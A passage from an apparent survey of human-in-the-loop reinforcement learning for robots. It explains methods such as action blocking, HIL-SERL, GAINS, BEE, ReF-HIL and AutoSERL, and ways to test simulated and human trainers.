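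Obedience also makes bad advice more harmful, because the agent follows stored advice instead of its own estimates until the person replaces that advice. In one simulation, the agent extended its advice to squares next to walls and kept walking into the walls for many episodes. Krening and Feigh expect that a real person would have corrected this quickly. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that a person can give useful advice only if they know a good way to do the task.

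### Blocking an action before it happens

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) puts a program between the agent and its environment. A person decides whether the program lets an action through, replaces it or blocks it. The program works with any learning algorithm because it changes only what the agent does and observes.

Suppose the robot in the corridor tries to step from square 1 into the stairwell. The program blocks the step, reports that the robot is still on square 1, and gives it a large penalty. It also stores the step so that it can block it automatically next time. Once the robot has tried every dangerous step, the person can leave. In a larger task, a classifier has to learn from the person's decisions which actions to block.

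The person only needs to know roughly how much each action is worth. If each of their estimates is within β of the true value, the program can block any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest. Abel and colleagues prove that this never blocks the best action, and that no action it allows is more than 4β worse than the best. For example, suppose β is 1 and the best action is worth 10, but the person estimates 9. An action worth 6 that the person estimates at 7 is still allowed, because its estimate is exactly 2β below the highest. The 4β limit applies to each step separately, so an agent that made the worst permitted mistake on every step could lose up to 4β/(1 − γ) in total, or 40β when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

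In a simple video game with a penalty for moving the paddle too fast, an agent without blocking had total returns about five times worse over 400,000 actions than one with blocking. A program did the blocking in this test. A person would have to watch for a long time. They would also have to recognise some dangers well in advance, as Abel and colleagues note, because a fast car can't stop at the last second.

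### Taking the controls

Blocking an action prevents a mistake but doesn't show the robot what to do instead. In HIL-SERL, a person takes over and shows it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe this system, which much of the 2026 work builds on or compares itself with. Training works like this:

1. People provide examples from which a classifier learns to recognise success in camera images. The robot will get a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.
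2. A person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The system stores these demonstrations in one buffer.
3. The robot attempts the task, and the system stores its experience in a second buffer.
4. When the robot needs help, the person takes over using a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves the arm in three dimensions, and then hands control back. The corrections go into both buffers.
5. Meanwhile, the learning algorithm takes half of each training batch from each buffer, updates its action values and policy, and regularly sends the new policy to the robot.

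The algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, including the person's. It doesn't have to copy those actions, so the robot can become better than its trainer.

Luo and colleagues taught robots to flip an object in a pan, whip a block out of a Jenga tower, and assemble parts of a computer, a car dashboard and an IKEA shelf. Some tasks needed two arms. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained to imitate the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast.

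### When do people step in?

HIL-SERL stores the person's actions but doesn't treat the takeover as criticism. Other methods penalise the robot's last action before a takeover, which works only if people step in at the right moment. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing two operators 100 videos of robots failing at tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would take over.

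More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, which is 33 actions if a robot chooses ten a second. An operator who is always late also adds a bias, because the penalty falls on something the robot did after the mistake. Live takeovers may be more or less consistent than these marks, since the operators knew what was coming after the first viewing but had no robot to protect.

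GAINS gives the robot 10 points for success and −1 for the action just before a takeover. It learns a distribution of possible returns for each action, rather than only the average. The robot samples several actions from its policy and takes the one whose return distribution has the highest average over its lower part.

Suppose a hard push returns 9 in six cases out of ten and −1 in the other four, while a gentle push always returns 4.5. The hard push has the higher average, 5.0. But if the robot counts only the worst 70% of cases, the hard push averages 3.3 and the robot chooses the gentle one. Counting only the worst cases makes the robot avoid actions that sometimes lead to takeovers, even if the timing of the takeovers is erratic, but it doesn't identify which takeovers were late.

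GAINS reached over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes on two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. It reached 94% on a simulated task of arranging boxes. Without the cautious choice of actions, success on the simulated task fell by 13.4% and there were 28 more safety violations. Standard settings limit the effect of any prediction error larger than 1, which weakens the signal from a success worth 10. Raising that threshold to 10 affected success more than the cautious choice of actions did, accounting for a 30.7% difference.

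It is unclear how much of GAINS's improvement comes from handling inconsistent people, because Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the inconsistency. In the simulations, people chose when to intervene, but a trained policy supplied the corrections. For the two tasks where GAINS had its clearest lead, the researchers had trained that policy with GAINS, which may have favoured the method.

### Which part of a correction to trust

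A person who takes over may move some joints of the robot's arm more consistently than others. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, measured this for a robot plugging in a phone charger. The spread of people's corrections was about three times as large for the least consistent of seven joints as for the most consistent.

BEE starts with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers keep this model fixed and train a smaller policy to adjust its proposals. A separate network learns from past takeovers how a person would probably correct each proposal, and how much the correction would vary in each part of the movement. The policy then looks for the most valuable action while keeping this quantity below a limit:

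average over parts of [(action − predicted correction) / predicted spread]²

If the person's corrections have a spread of 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another, a departure of 0.1 from the predicted correction adds a penalty of 1 for the first joint and 0.11 for the second. The policy therefore stays close to the person's corrections where they are consistent and can experiment more where they vary.

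The table compares success rates after the same amount of robot experience. RLT, an earlier method, also adjusts a fixed model but treats all parts of a correction alike.

| Task | Original model | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Align a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

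BEE averaged 91.2% and RLT 57.5%. A third method, DSRL, which doesn't use corrections, averaged 42.1%. People controlled the robot for 30.5% of training steps with BEE and 49.0% with RLT. Simply imitating the corrections with a method called DAgger reduced success with the charger from 90% to 63.3%.

BEE measures reliability by consistency, so it handles variance but not bias. If an operator always tilts the charger slightly too far, the predicted spread for that movement is small, and the limit keeps the policy close to the excessive tilt. A designer could check for this by having a second operator correct some of the same proposals.

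### Why a rescue makes a mistake look good

Suppose a robot makes a mistake, a person takes over, and the task succeeds ten steps after the mistake. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mistake gets 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, of the credit for a full success, even if the robot alone would usually have failed.

Without help, the robot would succeed 20% of the time after a clumsy grip and 80% of the time after a firm one, with success again coming ten steps later. The table shows the average return for each grip if a person rescues some of the attempts that would have failed.

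| Failures rescued | Clumsy grip | Firm grip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Half | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The more reliably a person takes over when the robot is failing, the less the robot can learn about which grip is better. If the person notices only the failures that follow a clumsy grip, that grip scores 0.90 and the firm one 0.72, so the robot learns to prefer the clumsy grip. Collecting more attempts with the same person won't correct this.

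Penalising takeovers helps a little. If the penalty is a tenth of the success reward, as in GAINS, and a person rescues every failure immediately, the clumsy grip scores 0.82 and the firm grip 0.88. The firm grip correctly ranks higher again, but the difference is only a ninth of what it should be.

The learning rule determines how much of this error reaches the robot. An algorithm that learns from recorded returns takes in all of it. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Max-Q, another recent method. HIL-SERL instead values an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of what the robot's own policy would do next. In principle, this gives the robot no credit for the person's skill. But the robot has to learn that estimate from experience, and if the person prevents every failure, it has few examples of what its own next actions would have led to.

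### Keeping the person's success separate

ReF-HIL learns a separate set of values from successful human experience. This experience includes the demonstrations and, when a person takes over and finishes the task, the steps the person performed. It excludes the robot's steps before the takeover, so the rescue can't raise their value in this set. The person can also mark a situation as beyond recovery, which gives it the value of certain failure.

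These separate values guide the robot's main estimates in two ways. First, they set a minimum value for the human-like action, which is the one a policy trained on the successful human data would take. Training penalises the main estimate for falling below this minimum but not for rising above it. Second, training pushes the values of up to ten robot actions before each takeover below the value of the human-like action in the same situation. It does this even if a rescue has raised the value of a clumsy grip to 0.90.

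A "fence" also keeps the robot near actions that people have taken. Inside the fence, the robot can choose whichever action has the highest value, with no penalty for differing from the person. Outside it, an action's value falls the further it is from the human-like action.

In tests on five real tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and its final success rates ranged from 91.7% to 100%. On the longest task, routing two branches of a cable, success fell from 95.0% to 46.7% without the guidance from separate values, and by 18.3 percentage points without the fence that keeps the robot near human actions. On the gear assembly task, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the time needed, so staying near human actions can also limit a robot's performance.

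These tests removed the minimum values and the correction for actions before takeovers together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the correction, which stops a rescue from making the actions before it look good. How well the correction works also depends on how quickly the person reacts. It covers the ten actions before a takeover, which took this robot one second. If the person reacts two seconds late, the correction misses the mistake and lowers the value of the actions that followed it. If the person reacts quickly, it may penalise good actions from before the mistake.

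In this comparison, HIL-SERL scored 16.7% on its best task and 0% on two others. These scores are weak evidence about its limits, because its developers had trained it for longer on most tasks and the researchers who ran the comparison had to adapt it to a different robot.

### Can the robot do without the person?

People get tired, react inconsistently and cost money for every hour of training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) therefore replaces human takeovers with fixed rules. Its system, AutoSERL, compares the robot's position with a moving section of a single demonstration. If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from that section, a motion planner moves it to the nearest point on the section, unless that would mean going backwards. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the system returns it to a safe position and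 replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system permanently stops intervening.

The robot learned six tasks, including inserting plugs and opening a drawer, and succeeded in all 50 tests of each. The table compares its training time in minutes with that of HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and a person available to help.

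| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hang up correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Open a drawer | 45 | 45 |

The robot did more than copy its demonstration. In one case, it learned to insert a plug in 54 steps after a demonstration that took 99.

Fixed rules for when to intervene remove the variation in a person's timing, but automatic rescues, like human ones, can make a robot's mistakes look better than they were. When the help stops, the robot faces the consequences of its own actions. When the researchers left the help on throughout drawer training, performance peaked and then got worse.

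A person still gave the demonstration, chose the recovery points and labelled each attempt as a success or failure. These comparisons also used the same starting arrangement every time. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that one demonstration can't show how to recover from many different kinds of failure. Automatic rescues look like the better choice for a robot that gets stuck in the same few ways, with a person on call for failures the rules don't cover.

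## How can a feedback design be tested?

Researchers often test a new algorithm with a simulated teacher, a program that gives feedback in place of a person. It can answer thousands of questions in seconds, and because it works from a programmed reward, researchers can measure exactly how much of that reward the trained agent earns. But the programmer also decides what mistakes the simulated teacher makes. If the algorithm and the simulated teacher share a wrong assumption about people, the test can't reveal it. MTIRL, for instance, assumes that trainers make independent errors, and it was tested only with simulated trainers whose errors were independent.

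### Simulated teachers with faults

Earlier tests had mostly used a teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher total reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark whose teachers have faults. For a clip of H steps with rewards r(1) to r(H), the teacher calculates

score = sum over t of γ^(H−t) · r(t)

When shown two clips, the program can skip the question if both are poor, or declare a tie if their totals are close. Otherwise, it chooses between them by applying the Boltzmann model, with rationality parameter β, to their scores. The factor γ gives less weight to the early steps of each clip, to imitate a teacher who remembers the end best. The program then reverses its choice with probability ε.

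| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0 | always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | errs mainly when the scores are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | reverses one answer in ten, however obvious |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | puts 65% of the weight on the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip |
| Skip | minimum total | ignores pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | minimum difference | calls close pairs a tie |

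The thresholds for Skip and Equal are a tenth of the agent's current average score per clip. If the agent averages 20 points per clip, Skip ignores pairs in which neither clip reaches 2 points, and at an average of 40 that threshold rises to 4. Both teachers' thresholds therefore rise as the agent improves, but the teachers never reverse a preference between two clips.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE did better in most of the environments, and the researchers describe no case in which changing the teacher reversed that ranking. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. Having PEBBLE assume that 10% of answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues had done, helped only marginally with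 the Mistake teacher.

On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, although Oracle never gave a wrong answer. Perhaps a definite answer about two nearly equal clips makes the reward model overestimate a trivial difference.

### What these teachers leave out

Stoc and Mistake have variance but no bias, because their most likely answer is always the right one. Myopic has a very simple bias. The table compares some findings about people with how these teachers work.

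| People | B-Pref's teachers |
|---|---|
| may judge a clip by regret | judge by the reward inside the clip |
| change their standards during a session, even if the agent doesn't change | use the same reward throughout |
| often repeat the same misjudgement | make each error independently |
| disagree about what counts as a near miss | all work from one reward |
| are fooled more often by convincing errors | can't be fooled by appearances |

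B-Pref also covers only comparisons, so it can't test how an algorithm handles hints about the next action, sympathetic praise, weaning or late signals. Researchers could program any of these habits, but only after someone has observed them in people.

### The same task with people and with a program

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) directly tested how well a simulated teacher predicts results with people. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. One version learned from an always-correct program and the other from the majority vote of 50 people on each pair of clips. More than 2,000 people took part. Each version learned from ten rounds of 100 answers, then kept training without new answers. The table gives each version's reward as a share of the reward earned by a robot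 trained on the programmed reward.

| Task | Before the last round: people | Before the last round: program | After it: people | After it: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

If the test had stopped at the last round of feedback, the program would have seemed an excellent substitute for people. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people are less able to guide a robot once its behaviour is close to the target. Adding raters probably wouldn't help, because a majority vote of 50 raters already removes most independent errors.

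Agreement between raters would have been a misleading sign of quality. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), just before the human-trained robots fell behind. In a separate test after the first round, robots trained on only the 100 pairs that people agreed about most did worse at standing and walking than robots trained on 100 random pairs.

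At the very start, when people and the program judged the same clips of almost random movement, the people's answers produced better robots on all three tasks, even though they matched the program's only 58–75% of the time. Metcalf and colleagues think this was because people declared ties and the program didn't. That explanation fits the success of B-Pref's Equal teacher.

The comparison favours the program, because the reward that scored the robots also generated the program's answers. People with a slightly different idea of how a robot should stand would look like worse teachers. But that may not explain the whole gap. The robot that people taught to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once, which they presumably didn't intend.

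### How often do researchers test with people?

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, leaving out language models. They found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than their own authors. They list 22 that did, but one of these is also listed among those that did not, so the true share could be exactly half. Only 41% of the 22 included non-experts, and none described its participants well enough to show whom the results apply to. The median number of participants was 19 among the 18 studies that reported it.

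Muslimani and Taylor also ran their own study, in which 16 people compared clips of a swinging pole. With human teachers, their method beat PEBBLE, and in one of the two tasks it did about as well as it did with a program as the teacher. But the instructions advised people to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher. Such advice makes people answer more like a program, so the result is weaker evidence about trainers who have only a goal in mind.

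Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots that work alongside people. They included only studies with real participants, so the review shows what researchers measure in such studies but not how common they are. Eight studies counted how much feedback people gave, while only two checked whether it was correct. One measured trust and one measured perceived safety, although these robots share a workspace with people. Even in the larger studies, the participants didn't represent the robots' intended users.

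### Ratings from eight people

The human test of R4, which learns from the order of ratings, shows in more detail how people differ from a program. Kharyal and colleagues had seven people rate 159 clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six people rate 115 clips of a one-legged robot hopping. Five of the eight participants did both. The clips came from an agent's training, so they ranged from immediate falls to skilled movement. People could replay a clip, skip it, or add a lower rating if it was worse than any they had seen before.

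The researchers drew 100 ratings at random from each person's set for each task. They trained five reward models on those ratings and then trained a new agent on each model. The hopping agents reached an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for agents trained with an earlier rating method on the same people's ratings. On the reaching task, agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones.

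People's ratings differed a lot from the simulated ones. The simulated teacher sorted clips by their true return into classes of equal size, while people used the classes very unevenly, and some put a single clip in a class. This matters for R4 because every update uses one clip from each class. A clip that is alone in its class is used in every update, while a clip in a class of 20 is used in one out of 20, so misjudging a clip that is alone in its class can have a large effect.

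People also gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Some of this was probably noise, but the instructions had asked them to prefer slow, controlled movements, so someone who marked down a jerky reach was following them. Kharyal and colleagues report no repeated ratings of the same clip, though these would have helped to separate noise from preference. The difference matters because their analysis shows that R4 can recover the right order from noisy ratings only if better clips still get higher ratings on average.

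Seven of the eight participants had a background in computing. The participants also rated recorded clips rather than training their own agents, so the study couldn't measure how their feedback would change as their agents improved.

### Testing the trainers

A designer can check for trainer bias and variance before training begins. The simplest check is to ask each trainer some of the same questions twice, well apart and without telling them. If the questions compare two clips, the clips should swap sides the second time, so that a trainer who always picks the left one contradicts themselves every time instead of appearing perfectly consistent. Fifty repeated questions are enough to measure an agreement rate of 76% to within about 12 percentage points.

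Repeated questions can't reveal a mistake that the trainer makes both times, so the designer also needs cases with known answers. Some should be cases that a trainer with a suspected bias would get wrong. For example, a designer who suspects that trainers overvalue smooth movement could mix in ten smooth failures and ten clumsy successes.

| Trainer | Smooth failures misjudged | Clumsy successes misjudged | Correct overall |
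|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 60% |
| B | 8 | 0 | 60% |

Both trainers have the same overall score, but more answers from trainer A should help if the errors are independent, while more from trainer B would only reinforce the agent's high rating of smooth failures. The designer can use the same cases to calibrate a model of each trainer.

The designer can test whether feedback depends on the agent's earlier behaviour by showing the same clip to different groups after poor, average or good runs, as MacGlashan and colleagues did with their virtual dogs. This takes more people than most studies have. Each group needs about 16 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two groups, and about 63 for half a standard deviation.

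### Testing the trained agent

Consistent feedback can still produce a poor agent, as it did for some of the card-game trainers, so the designer has to train agents on the feedback and test them. The measure of success must be separate from the feedback, so it cannot be the reward model's score or the trainers' approval. For a robot, it could be the share of attempts completed from unfamiliar starting positions, in runs long enough to reveal circling. The measure must also match what the designer asked people to teach, or the designer will mistake trainers who followed instructions for bad ones.

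Results for each trainer matter as much as the average. Suppose ten people each train a robot and 80% of all attempts succeed. Every robot might succeed 80% of the time, or eight might always succeed and two never. In the second case, a fifth of users would have a useless robot. Training several agents on each person's feedback, as Kharyal and colleagues did, helps show whether a failure came from the feedback or from random variation in training.

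A small study can easily miss such failures. If one trainer in ten would produce a failing robot, a study of eight people has a 43% chance of including no such trainer. With 19 people the chance is 14%, and getting it below 5% takes 29 people.

### Can trainers tell whether their feedback helped?

Trainers are often wrong about whether the agent has improved, so asking them is an unreliable test, though it would take much less work. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied 280 people who corrected an agent's moves on a board with coloured balls and lava. After each of five rounds, the system picked the ready-made policy that best matched the corrections. In a group that received every update automatically, only 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards.

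The other participants watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had given their corrections, and another on a board chosen to make the difference in score as large as possible. The researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. When an update had made the agent worse overall, the first group chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is below chance, and the second group 72.7%.

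People who saw the familiar board rated their demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. They were also better at judging whether the agent had improved on that board. A replay of the corrected situation may therefore reassure a trainer even if the agent is getting worse in other situations.

Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they had a programmed score. A designer without such a score could look for situations where the old and new policies choose different actions, and show the trainer several of them before asking which agent to keep.
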